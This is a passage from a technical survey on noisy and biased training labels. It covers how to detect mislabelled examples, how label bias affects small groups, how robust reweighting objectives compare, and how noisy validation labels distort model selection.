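Area under the margin (AUM) instead tracks each example during training. At each epoch, it subtracts the network's highest score for any other class from its score for the recorded label, then averages these margins over training. A correctly labelled example might have margins of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, which average 3.6. A mislabelled one might have −3, −3, −2, 0 and 3, which average −1. By the last epoch the network has memorised the wrong label and the margin is positive, but the average is still negative because memorising the label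 took several epochs. The margin starts low because the network is also learning from similar examples with the right label.

AUM chooses a cut-off by moving some examples into an invented extra class, where their labels are certain to be wrong. It then uses the 99th percentile of these examples' averages as the boundary between correct and wrong labels, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes.

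Both methods require further training or records from the original training. Li, Fan and colleagues propose a test for people who have only the finished model. It examines which parameters an example's gradient would change, ignoring the size of the changes. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither class, and relabelling it "cat" gives a better match. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the test found 61% to 72% of the wrong labels, and at least 97% of its flags were correct. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, it found only 31% to 45%. Because the number of flags can fall well short of the number of errors, a random sample is a better way to estimate how many labels are wrong. Confident learning separated wrong from right labels about equally well, but it took about 100 times as much computation and fewer of its flags were correct.

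### Valid minority examples among the flags

These methods detect disagreement between a label and what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Like high loss, such disagreement can pick out rare but valid examples. Under the thresholds above, confident learning would flag a waterbird on land if the model assigned a 95% probability to landbird. AUM has the same weakness, because the many landbirds on land keep the waterbird's margin low for most of training.

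*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on a small synthetic dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the examples and five examples in each class have wrong labels. A detector based on the model's confidence gave its lowest trust scores to the rare class, because the model was less confident there. The paper proposes calibrating the model, which means adjusting its predicted probabilities on a held-out set until they match how often its predictions are right. After calibration, the detector flagged examples from both classes. Calibration also improved several detectors on a benchmark of 19 text and tabular datasets. But calibrating each class doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for a small group within a class, such as waterbirds on land.

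*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives a sense of how many valid examples an audit could wrongly delete. Its method uses a trained model's sensitivity to perturbation to find minority examples, not label errors. On the bird images, it flagged 70% of the minority examples and about 6% of the majority. If someone mistook these flags for label errors and deleted the flagged images, the minority groups would shrink from 240 images to 71, and their share of the data would fall from 5.0% to 1.6%.

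The paper argues that wrongly flagging a majority example does little harm because the example just gets extra weight. This is true only if the example is labeled correctly.

Automatically deleting flagged labels is therefore dangerous in a project meant to help small groups. It is safer to count the flagged labels by group, have people review them, and remove or correct only those the reviewers reject. If there are too many to review, checking a random sample from each group will show roughly what proportion are real errors.

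### Label bias and underrepresentation

When a model serves a group badly, a natural response is to collect more data from that group or increase its weight. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested whether too little data was the main problem. They damaged the training and validation data of seven datasets in two ways. In one experiment, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. In the other, they changed a fraction of the group's positive labels to negative, and called that fraction the flip factor. They left the test data unchanged and used models without any fairness method.

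The table shows how many percentage points the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate fell below the advantaged group's. The Adult dataset appears twice, once divided by gender and once by marital status.

| Dataset | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
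| COMPAS | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Community crime rates | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH chest X-rays | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

In every row, flipping 20% of the group's positive labels left a gap at least as large as removing the group did. Some of the differences are small, and the increase in the gap from 20% flips was statistically significant in only four rows. Ceccon and colleagues add that a group with 20% of its positives flipped could be better off left out of training. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, but in five of those six the difference was within one standard deviation. The evidence that label bias does more damage than underrepresentation is much stronger than the evidence for leaving a group out of training.

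Biased labels widened the gap in true-positive rates most where the other features revealed group membership. The models did not receive protected attributes such as gender and race as inputs. In the chest X-rays, however, a classifier could identify the patient's gender from the image almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), so the model could learn a separate, biased rule for one group. In COMPAS and Folktables, the AUC for predicting race was below 0.7, and the biased labels also lowered the advantaged group's true-positive rate, which kept the gap small. A small gap can therefore mean that biased labels have harmed both groups.

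Ceccon and colleagues combine three measurements into a "data bias profile": the difference in the groups' shares of the data, how well the other features predict group membership, and a measure of label bias called separation difference. Separation difference is based on how well a model ranks recorded positives above recorded negatives. It averages two comparisons, one between the within-group rankings and one between the cross-group rankings. It rose with the flip factor on nearly all the datasets, but barely on COMPAS. It has no threshold for too much bias, so it is better suited to comparing datasets than to deciding whether one is fit to use.

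Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It also requires providers to examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so providers should check the current text for the date.

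### When every annotator shares the bias

Suppose a dataset records 30% of group B as qualified. Half of the group may have been qualified, with annotators wrongly rejecting a random 40% of them, or 30% may have been qualified, with every label correct. Both cases produce the same features with the same labels in the same proportions, so no calculation on the dataset can distinguish them. Asking more annotators doesn't help if they have the same bias, because they will agree with one another. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

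Wrong labels are easier to detect when enough of the other labels are correct for them to stand out. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) changed 20% of the labels in one class of handwritten digits and left the other 80% correct. They found nearly 90% of the wrong labels by estimating how much each training example affected the model's predictions.

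Label errors are harder to find in RVL-CDIP. The best reported model disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels. If about 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the errors, on documents outside its training set. Some of these documents have near-duplicates in the training data, which makes the errors easier to reproduce. Searching for labels that the model disagrees with would miss every error it reproduces.

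Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, show how the signal fades as bias spreads through a group. In segmentation, the label is an outline of an object, and the model classifies each pixel as inside or outside it. In photographs of faces, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women and left the men's unchanged. They then applied confident learning to the pixels and compared the rate of suspected errors in the two groups.

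The rate stayed between 2.7% and 3.3% for men. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no added errors to 9.3% when a quarter of the outlines were too small and 15.0% when half were. The method also detected that the outlines were too small rather than too large. Both signals weakened when all the women's outlines were too small, because the model had learned the small outlines as the normal pattern.

Comparing the model's accuracy in the two groups was even less reliable. Parikh and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between the groups rose from 5.5 points to 17.0 when measured against the correct outlines, but fell from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the recorded ones.

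Rates of suspected errors can differ between groups even without added bias. In a set of skin-lesion images, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before Parikh and colleagues changed anything. They caution that harder images or a different annotation style could explain the gap. To find out, people who don't share the original annotators' habits would have to check the outlines independently.

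A second measurement of the same quantity, taken from outside the dataset, can help if it depends less on the suspected source of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with laboratory results as well as diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than White patients. The laboratory results are valuable confirmation because diagnosis counts might also understate illness in people who see doctors less often.

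Later outcomes offer another check. If applicants from group B who barely met the standard perform better than similar applicants from group A, the reviewers may have held B to a higher standard. A company rarely sees how rejected applicants would have performed, unless it accepts a few of them at random or can follow their careers elsewhere. The outcomes may be biased too. Arrest records, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

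An auditor can test annotators for bias directly with an experiment. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest showing health professionals two patient profiles that are identical except for names associated with different ethnicities. An auditor can do the same with annotators, giving each version of a file to different people at random. A difference in the labels is evidence of bias, even if nobody knows the right answer. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the labels are unbiased, because a name is only one of the ways group membership can affect a judgement, and Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

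## Choosing an objective that fits the faults in the data

An objective that protects small groups when some labels are wrong must distinguish mislabelled examples from neglected ones. Loss alone can't do this, because both kinds have high losses. Each remedy therefore adds an assumption, such as that scattered errors have the highest losses, that neglected groups share a simple feature, or that similar examples have the same true label. The audit shows which of these is plausible for a given dataset.

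### Discounting large losses

Negative tilt reduces the influence of examples that the model fits badly. With t = −2, an example with a loss of 3.0 gets about 1/330 the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. This works well when errors are scattered and the model fits no valid group badly. Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the training targets with random values in a regression that predicts the activity of chemical compounds. The test error was 2.83 with ERM and 1.10 with t = −2, close to the 1.07 that ERM reached on the correct examples alone.

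In *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025) prove when this kind of discounting recovers the true labels. Their method reweights examples, within a set limit, to make the model's loss as low as possible, so training can "forget" examples that do not fit. DRO instead reweights them to make the loss as high as possible, which they note would increase the effect of mislabelled examples. When the limit is a KL divergence, their objective is a negatively tilted loss plus a term for the limit, and the method adjusts t during training.

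Suppose a fraction r of the labels is wrong. Dropping exactly those examples and spreading their weight evenly over the rest requires a KL divergence of −log(1 − r), or 0.223 when r is 20%. Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that when the divergence is limited to this value, the best classifier gives the true label for every input. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent the true rule, the same noise rate for every input, and a true label that is more common than any wrong one. Label bias can violate the last assumption. For example, if reviewers reject 60% of a group's qualified members, most of those people have the wrong label.

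The limit also has to be accurate if the data contain a small group. Suppose there are two classes, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the small group makes up 2% of the data. The true rule agrees with 80% of the recorded labels, while a model that is right about the majority and wrong about the whole minority agrees with 78.8%. If someone overestimates the noise rate by 1.2 percentage points or more, the limit allows training to drop every example that contradicts the second model. Both models then reach a loss of zero, so the objective no longer favors the true rule.

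Negative tilt also tends to make early mistakes permanent. A badly fitted example loses weight, so the model learns less from it and its loss stays high. If the model starts by relying on backgrounds, waterbirds on land may never gain enough weight to correct that reliance. Under positive tilt, a badly fitted example gains weight, which lowers its loss and then reduces its weight again.

Negative tilt can fail when the errors are structured. In Li and colleagues' synthetic regression, training with negative tilt resisted random noise but fitted the corrupted points when they formed a pattern of their own. For a simpler example, suppose 60% of the data points are correct and scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 40% are corrupted and all lie exactly at 10. We want to estimate the centre of the correct points, using squared distance as the loss. ERM gives the average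 of all the points, 4. With t = −2, the tilted loss is 0.66 at the true centre and 0.46 at the corrupted cluster, so minimising it puts the estimate at the corrupted cluster even though most points are correct. This happens because such a strong tilt gives little weight to many correct points that lie only a normal distance from 0, while the corrupted points all have zero loss at 10. With t = −0.5, the true centre has the lower loss, 1.71 against 1.83.

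Noise-aware training may help small groups less, even where it works on the whole. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) built a two-class problem from CIFAR-10 photographs and inverted some of the images to create two groups, the smaller making up 30% of the data. They then flipped a growing share of the training labels and tested three noise-aware methods, one of which used a robust loss. The models' calibration for the majority held steady while fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but their calibration for the minority was sensitive to label errors even at low rates.

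Adebayo and colleagues had found the same difference between groups under ordinary training. They suggest that a small group has too few correct examples left for the model to learn its pattern. Their experiment measured calibration, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many more minority images the models misclassified. The minority in their experiment was 30% of the data, and the shortage of correct examples would be worse in the bird and face datasets, where the minority is only 1% to 5%.

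### Trimming before upweighting

DORO combines discounting with DRO by trimming the highest losses first. Zhai and colleagues assume that the training data are a mixture,

training data = (1 − ε) × clean data + ε × outliers

where ε is below one half and the outliers can be anything. This is Huber's contamination model, a standard one in robust statistics. For each batch of n training examples, the algorithm does the following:

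1. Compute the loss on every example and sort the examples by loss.
2. Discard the ε × n examples with the highest losses, rounded down to a whole number.
3. Compute the DRO loss on the rest. For CVaR, this is the average loss over the worst fraction alpha of them.
4. Update the model to reduce that loss, and go on to the next batch.

With a batch of 200, ε = 5% and α = 20%, the algorithm discards the ten examples with the highest losses and trains on the 38 with the highest losses among the remaining 190. Discarded examples stay in the dataset, so the algorithm can train on them in later batches if their losses fall.

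DORO rounds down the number of examples it discards, which matters for small batches. With 32 examples and ε = 1%, that number is 0.32 before rounding, so DORO discards nothing and becomes ordinary DRO. At this ε, a batch must have at least 100 examples for DORO to discard any.

The trimmed fraction must be at least as large as the true noise rate, because any mislabeled examples left over will be among those with the highest remaining losses. Suppose 5% of examples are mislabeled and have the highest losses. Without trimming, CVaR with alpha at 10% gives them half its weight. Trimming 2% of the data reduces their share only to 31%, while trimming 5% removes them entirely. The theory has the same requirement. If ε exceeds the true rate, one can still describe the data as clean data plus a fraction ε of "outliers", some of which are valid. No such description exists if ε is below the true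 rate, and every set the algorithm could keep then contains some contamination.

Trimming too much removes the examples that DRO is meant to help. If a valid minority of 2% has the next-highest losses after the 5% of wrong labels, trimming 7% removes the whole minority. If the two groups have similar losses, even trimming the correct 5% would remove about 71% of each. DORO therefore works only if wrong labels have clearly higher losses than rare valid examples. It also fails on wrong labels with low losses, which occur when a large network has memorised them or when they follow a consistent bias.

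Zhai and colleagues prove how close the best model under the trimmed objective comes to the best possible CVaR loss on clean data. If the squared loss on clean data has a finite average, the gap is at most

C × σ × √ε

where σ is the square root of that average and C depends on alpha. Reducing ε from 4% to 1% halves the bound. If very large losses are rarer on clean data, the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to ε^(3/4) when the average fourth power of the loss is finite. For chi-squared DRO under the same condition, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(1/4). Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates in general.

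Their guarantee for groups is weaker. It limits the loss of the worst group to three times the trimmed CVaR loss or

3σ ÷ alpha × √(ε ÷ (1 − ε)),

whichever is larger, with alpha set to the share of the smallest group. For a group of 5%, with σ = 1 and 1% contamination, the second quantity is 6.0. A two-class model that gives every example a probability of 50% has a loss of only 0.69, so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing useful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* adds that these theorems concern the exact minimum of the objective, and that Zhai and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm gets near it.

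### Tilting at two levels

Hierarchical tilting uses groups to separate the two tasks. Li and colleagues first calculate a tilted loss for each group g, with tilt τ:

group loss = (1/τ) × log( mean over the group of exp(τ × loss) )

They then combine the group losses with a second tilt, t:

total loss = (1/t) × log( sum over groups of (group's share of the data) × exp(t × group loss) )

A negative τ gives less weight to badly fitted examples within each group, and a positive t gives more weight to groups whose remaining loss is high. Groups can be defined by class, demographic or any other attribute recorded for each training example. If τ equals t, the formula reduces to ordinary tilting of individual examples. As τ approaches zero, each group's loss approaches the plain average of its examples' losses.

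Suppose 30% of the examples in group A have wrong labels and a loss of 3.0 each, while the rest have a loss of 0.1. Group B has clean labels and a loss of 0.6 on every example. The average loss is 0.97 in A and 0.60 in B, so group DRO would train on A, where most of the loss comes from wrong labels. With a tilt of τ = −2 within groups, the loss is 0.28 for A and 0.60 for B. B now has the higher loss, and a tilt of t = 2 across groups gives each member of B on average 1.9 times the weight of a member of A.

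This depends on the model already being right about most of each group. If it relies on a shortcut that fails for a whole minority group, the correctly labelled members have high losses and the mislabelled ones have low losses. Suppose 10% of the group is mislabelled, with a loss of 0.05, and the other 90% has a loss of 3.0. With τ = −2, the mislabelled examples receive 98% of the weight within the group. The group's tilted loss is also only 1.2, compared with a plain average of 2.7, so the second tilt gives the group less weight.

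The signs of the tilts must change when a whole group is mislabelled. The inner tilt has no correct examples to favour, and a positive outer tilt increases the group's weight because its loss is high. If the groups are annotators, a negative outer tilt is better because it gives less weight to annotators whose labels the model can't fit. Li and colleagues used t = −2 across their 100 simulated annotators, 80 of whom labelled at random. Accuracy was 82.5%, which matched training on the 20 reliable annotators alone and beat the 77.7% reported for an earlier method designed for this problem.

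Random labels are easy to discount because they contain no pattern for a model to learn. If the 80 annotators had instead shared a bias, their labels would have been consistent, so the 20 careful annotators would have had the higher loss and a negative tilt would have discounted them. High loss in one demographic group is also not a good enough reason to apply a negative tilt across groups, since that would reduce the influence of a group on which the model already performs badly.

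### Restricting which examples can gain weight

DRO works like a game in which an opponent chooses the worst weights. Under CVaR, the opponent can pick any examples, including unrelated mislabelled ones. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* replaces this opponent with a small model that assigns each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on its label and the main network's features for it. The small model is trained to give high weights to examples whose loss is above a threshold and low weights to the rest, with a penalty on its complexity to keep its rule simple.

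A simple weighting rule can pick out waterbirds with trees behind them, but not 200 unrelated images that annotators happened to mislabel. Giving those images more weight would also give more weight to many correctly labelled images with the same features, whose low losses make them a poor choice for a rule meant to emphasize high losses.

The method assumes that every neglected group has such a simple description, so groups defined by an obscure combination of features may get no help. It can also fail when a simple rule picks out the wrong labels, for instance because they all come from one camera or one clinic. The paper warns that the opponent would then put its weight on those examples and the main model would memorise them. The opponent's inputs increase this risk because the main network's features help it distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. A rule such as "looks like a landbird,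 labelled as a waterbird" may therefore be simple, and only the penalty discourages the opponent from using it.

In the paper's experiments, the restriction worked as intended. On the bird and face images, the tenth of the training data with the highest weights contained a larger share of minority examples than under CVaR or *Just Train Twice*. Weakening the penalty moved the results towards those of CVaR. Without added noise, the restriction did little harm. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was about 86%, similar to *Just Train Twice*, although group DRO did better by using group labels.

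### Relying on similar examples

Similar examples usually have the same true label, so an example's label can be checked against those of its neighbours without using its loss. kNN-RAD, a method from Stromberg and colleagues, corrects labels this way before reweighting. It compares examples by the features that a trained network computes for them, finds each example's k nearest neighbours, and replaces its label with the one that most of them have. It does this once and then applies RAD, the two-stage method, to the corrected labels.

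If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class and 30% of labels are wrong at random, a majority vote is wrong 16% of the time with 5 neighbours, 5% with 15, and about 0.1% with 51. Noisier labels therefore need more neighbours. But a small group may not have that many members nearby, in which case the vote includes examples from other groups. Stromberg and colleagues found that the coloured digits needed fewer neighbours than the birds and faces, because each class was split into several clusters, some of which lay close to the other class.

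The method assumes that errors are random, that well under half of the labels in each neighbourhood are wrong, and that the network's features separate the true classes. Stromberg and colleagues took their features from a network trained on clean labels and used a clean validation set. If the features reflect backgrounds more than birds, a waterbird on land has landbirds on land as its neighbours, and the vote changes its correct label to "landbird". When the errors are concentrated in the minority, the vote can keep the wrong labels, as it did in Jo and colleagues' experiments.

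POTER compares training examples with a clean reference set instead of with one another. Jo and colleagues build the reference set from validation images whose labels and groups are known, and give most of its weight to minority groups. The method then uses optimal transport to turn the training set into the reference set by moving weight between examples over the smallest total distance. Two images are farther apart the less alike they are, and the method forbids moves between images with different labels.

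This calculation gives each training example a score, f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if the example had more weight. POTER then sets

weight of an example = exp(−f/τ) ÷ sum of exp(−f/τ) over all examples

and trains the model once. The formula is the same as for negative tilt, with dissimilarity to the reference set in place of loss, and τ here controls how uneven the weights are. Because the scores don't come from the model being trained, a wrong label gains nothing from having a high loss. A landbird on land that someone labelled as a waterbird is compared with real waterbirds on land. If the features capture the bird, the image looks out of place and gets a low weight.

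On the clean bird images, the average weight was 10.2 times the ERM weight for waterbirds on land, 6.3 times for landbirds on water, and 0.3 times for landbirds on land. The weights also varied within groups, ranging from 0.9 to 16.1 for the middle half of the waterbirds on land.

The quality of the reference set limits how well POTER works. If a group is missing from the set, its training examples match nothing there well and may get less weight than under ERM. Jo and colleagues describe missing groups as an unsolved problem. If the people who labelled the reference set share the original annotators' bias, the method will favour examples with that bias. POTER also can't correct the wrong labels it discounts, so a minority with very few correctly labelled examples still has very few.

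### Guarantees for contaminated data

Much of the recent theory concerns Wasserstein DRO, in which the opponent moves examples a limited distance instead of reweighting them. For instance, it might slightly change every applicant's recorded income. The aim is a model that still works if future data differ a little from the training data. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee point out in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) that outliers can make the standard version's error arbitrarily large, even in simple regression problems.

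They change the measure of distance so that it ignores the fraction ε of the data that would be most expensive to move. They also limit the opponent to distributions that are not too spread out. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, their model's average loss on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

L × (ρ + √(d × ε))

where ρ is the allowed shift, d is the number of features, and L is how quickly the best model's loss can change as an example moves. With 1% contamination, √(d × ε) is 1 for 100 features and 10 for 10,000. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, although the bound improves if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the features.

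*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* criticises this formulation because, as the allowed shift goes to zero, it becomes a variant of CVaR that drops the best-fitted examples and keeps the worst-fitted ones. Contaminated data require the opposite. Nietert and colleagues' bound still holds in that case, but the protection comes from the limit on spread, not from removing outliers.

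The 2025 paper treats corruption and distribution shift as separate problems, in which someone first corrupts a fraction ε of the training data and the test data then shift. It covers linear models with losses that grow at most linearly with the error, such as logistic regression. For these models, Wasserstein DRO is equivalent to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters. The algorithm estimates the averages it needs with a method that tolerates corrupted examples. Its error is at most proportional to √ε and doesn't grow with the number of features, although more features require more data. It also runs in a practical amount of time, which the paper describes as a first for the two problems combined.

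These guarantees help little in choosing an objective for a neglected group. An average loss with a penalty on large parameters gives the group no extra weight, and neither paper's efficient algorithm covers neural networks. Of the theories described here, only the one by Zhai and colleagues gives a direct upper bound on the worst group's loss, and that bound is too loose to be useful when the group is small.

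### Better labels and plain ERM

Correcting labels can take less effort than working around them, because reviewers can concentrate on the examples that reweighting would favour. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples with 10% label noise and a 5% minority, the first model's error set contained 950 mislabelled majority examples and 450 valid minority ones. Reviewing those 1,400 examples would correct 95% of all the wrong labels. The first model's predictions would then match the corrected labels, leaving only the valid minority examples in the error set. Multiplying their weight by 20 would leave wrong labels with 0.3% of the total weight, compared with 52% before the review. The 50 mislabelled minority examples were never in the error set, so reviewers should check the minority separately if they can identify it.

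When there are too many suspicious labels to check, it may be better to rank them by their estimated effect on a group's results than by loss. Adebayo and colleagues estimate how much changing each training label would alter a chosen measure for a group, such as calibration. They combine the label's estimated effect on the model's parameters with the parameters' effect on the measure. They report that this ranking was 10% to 40% better than rankings based on loss at identifying training examples that improve the group's results. The method requires group labels and a correctly labelled test set.

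A project with biased labels needs a different label, independent reviewers, or a fairness criterion that suits the known pattern of errors. Discounting examples with high losses does not replace these measures, because when the bias is consistent, the correct labels can have the higher losses.

ERM is a reasonable choice when nobody can check the labels or build a clean reference set. It can still learn wrong labels, but it gives them no more weight than correct ones. It is also a good choice when an audit traces a group's high loss mainly to random label errors, since extra weight could then lower the training loss only by making the model memorise those errors. But ERM does not help a group that really is neglected. If the groups are known and the noise is scattered, fixed weights based on group size are a compromise. In Stromberg and colleagues' tests, they lost far less accuracy to noise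 than the two-stage methods did.

### From audit finding to objective

The recommendations in the table assume that the audit measured error rates separately for each group. Several are based on only one or two experiments with artificial noise, so every comparison of models should include one trained with ERM.

| Audit finding | Try first | Condition | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered noise, no neglected group | ERM if noise is low; otherwise mild negative tilt | Valid examples rarely have very high losses | Positive tilt, CVaR, two-stage methods |
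| Scattered noise and a neglected group | Relabel the error set, then upweight it. If that is impossible, use group-size weights, or DORO or bitrate-constrained DRO when groups are unknown | For DORO, wrong labels have the highest losses; for bitrate-constrained DRO, the group has a simple description | Upweighting unchecked errors; negative tilt alone |
| Noise concentrated in a minority | Relabel the minority; otherwise POTER | For POTER, a clean reference set that includes the minority | Correction by neighbours; group DRO on the uncorrected labels |
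| One unreliable annotator or source | Relabel or drop its labels, or use negative tilt across sources | Most other sources are reliable, and dropping this one doesn't remove a group | Positive tilt across sources |
| Label bias against a group | A better label or independent relabelling; otherwise equal opportunity | For equal opportunity, random one-way errors, accurate labels in the other group and similar true base rates | Group DRO, equalised odds, discounting high losses |
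| Clean labels, rare groups | Group DRO if groups are known; otherwise a two-stage method or CVaR | Noise rate well below the group's share; regularisation or early stopping | Negative tilt, trimming |
| Unknown | ERM for now, while reviewers relabel a random sample from each group | Some of the budget is available for labels | Any strong reweighting |

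## Tuning when the validation labels may also be wrong

Nearly every objective in the table has a setting to choose, such as the tilt, alpha, the trimmed fraction or the number of epochs. The usual way is to train a model at each of several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out validation data. The validation labels normally come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of error. These errors can change which model scores best.

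### How people choose the settings

For positive tilt, Li and colleagues tried t = 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200, and picked the value that gave the best fairness on the validation set without degrading average performance. When no value was best on both counts, they reported several. For noisy data they used t = −2 without tuning it for each dataset, because the error in their first regression experiments had changed by only 0.08 on average across values of t.

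The rule for positive tilt does not specify how much loss of average performance is acceptable. On the HIV-1 data with clean labels, t = 0.1 gave 84.0% accuracy on the rare class and 93.7% overall, while t = 50 gave 91.7% on the rare class and 92.4% overall. Someone has to decide, ideally before seeing the results, whether a gain of about eight points on the rare class justifies a loss of about one point overall.

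A value that works well on one dataset can also work poorly on another. For hierarchical tilting by example and class, the best tilt across classes on clean labels was 0.1 at a class imbalance of 4 to 1 and 50 at 20 to 1. After 30% of the labels had been reshuffled, the best values were 5 and 10, respectively. For CVaR, Li and colleagues tried alpha from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 and chose 0.5 for the milder imbalance and 0.1 for the stronger one.

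Researchers who care about small groups usually choose settings by worst-group accuracy. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), for example, tries 21 evenly spaced values of a robustness setting and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This works only if the validation labels correctly show which group is worst.

### Accuracy measured on noisy labels

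Suppose a two-class model has true accuracy a on some group, and a random fraction η of the group's validation labels is flipped, independently of the model's mistakes. A prediction agrees with the recorded label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − η). It also agrees if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)η, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives

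measured accuracy = (1 − 2η)a + η

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the same relation for any number of classes. They also trained a network on handwritten digits with 36% symmetric label noise, and its measured accuracy stayed very close to the predicted line throughout training.

As long as η is below one half, this kind of noise doesn't change how models rank by accuracy on a single group, but it shrinks the measured gaps between them. With 20% noise, a true difference of five points looks like three.

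Comparing groups with different noise rates is much less safe. Suppose group A has clean labels and group B has 20% noise. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on A and 90% on B, its measured accuracy will be 80% on A and 0.6 × 90% + 20% = 74% on B, so B looks like the worst group. The table compares this model with a second one that does worse on A and slightly better on B.

| | A, true | B, true | A, measured | B, measured | Worst group, true | Worst group, measured |
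|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 90% | 80% | 74% | 80% | 74% |
| Second model | 76% | 93% | 76% | 75.8% | 76% | 75.8% |

Selecting on measured worst-group accuracy picks the second model, which is four points less accurate on the group with the lowest true accuracy. The same mistake would occur when selecting from a whole grid of tilts. Even a perfect model would score only 80% measured accuracy on B, so any setting that raises accuracy on B at the expense of accuracy on A can look like an improvement.

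### Correcting for a known noise rate

If the noise rate is known, rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − η) ÷ (1 − 2η)

For group B this is (0.74 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60 = 90%. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed noise rate, and would be 84% at 15% noise and 98% at 25%. Near the correct value, each percentage point of error in η changes the estimate by (2a − 1) ÷ (1 − 2η) points, which is 1.3 here.

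An audit that relabels 200 random examples from group B and finds 40 errors puts the noise rate between about 14.5% and 25.5%. The corrected accuracy could then be from 84% to 99%. Scoring the model directly on the 200 corrected labels is better because it gives a margin of error of about four points and doesn't require the errors to be random. Correcting the accuracy for label noise is more useful when the noise rate is already well established, for instance from a large earlier audit of the same annotators.

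The rate also has to be the one within the recorded group, which can be far higher than the overall rate, as in the bird images. In the CelebA training set, 1,387 men are blond and 66,874 are not. If annotators recorded 0.5% of hair colours wrongly at random, they would label about 334 men without blond hair as blond, and these men would make up a fifth of the recorded blond group. A perfect model's measured accuracy on that group would then be about 80%. With 2% noise, half of the group would be mislabelled and the measured accuracy would be about 50%.

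Noise in test labels can also distort estimates of calibration error. Adebayo and colleagues kept trained models fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. In all six prediction tasks, the measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest.

### Errors that the model shares

The formula fails when the model tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose reviewers consistently mislabel 20% of a group. A model that learns their rule will score 100% on these labels, while a model that is always right will score 80%. Every selection rule based on these labels will favour the biased model. Correcting for 20% random noise gives the biased model an accuracy of 133%. An impossible value like this can indicate that the errors aren't random or that the assumed rate is wrong.

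Toner and Storkey proved that noisy validation labels guarantee the right choice of model for every possible dataset and set of models only if the noise is symmetric and its rate is low enough for the right label to remain the most common one. In one of their examples, 42% of each class's labels were changed to one particular other class, and choosing the depth of a decision tree by its accuracy on these labels gave a tree 18% less accurate than the best one. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing a model, but that cannot be true of every kind of noise.

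Noisy validation labels can work about as well as clean ones for deciding when to stop training a neural network. Toner and Storkey stopped training when accuracy on noisy validation labels had not improved for ten epochs, then went back to the model from the best epoch. They compared this with stopping based on clean validation labels, using ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. In 93% of the 60 combinations, the noisy labels did as well as the clean ones or the difference was within the margin of error. With ordinary log loss on noisy handwritten digits, final accuracy was 88.4% when stopping was based on noisy labels, 88.3% when it was based on clean labels, and 34.2% without early stopping.

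This success was partly due to the type of noise, which Toner and Storkey designed so that the right label remained the most common one. When they raised the noise beyond that point, the two stopping rules immediately gave different results. They also measured average accuracy, so the results don't show that noisy labels can identify the best epoch for a small group.

Choosing among different models may be harder than choosing among epochs of one network. In *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024), the model that scored best on noisy labels was less accurate than the true best in all 18 collections of models tested, by 1 to 16 points (median just under 4). *crowd-hpo* (2025) studies validation labels from crowd workers and reports that selection criteria designed for errors in those labels greatly improved on default settings.

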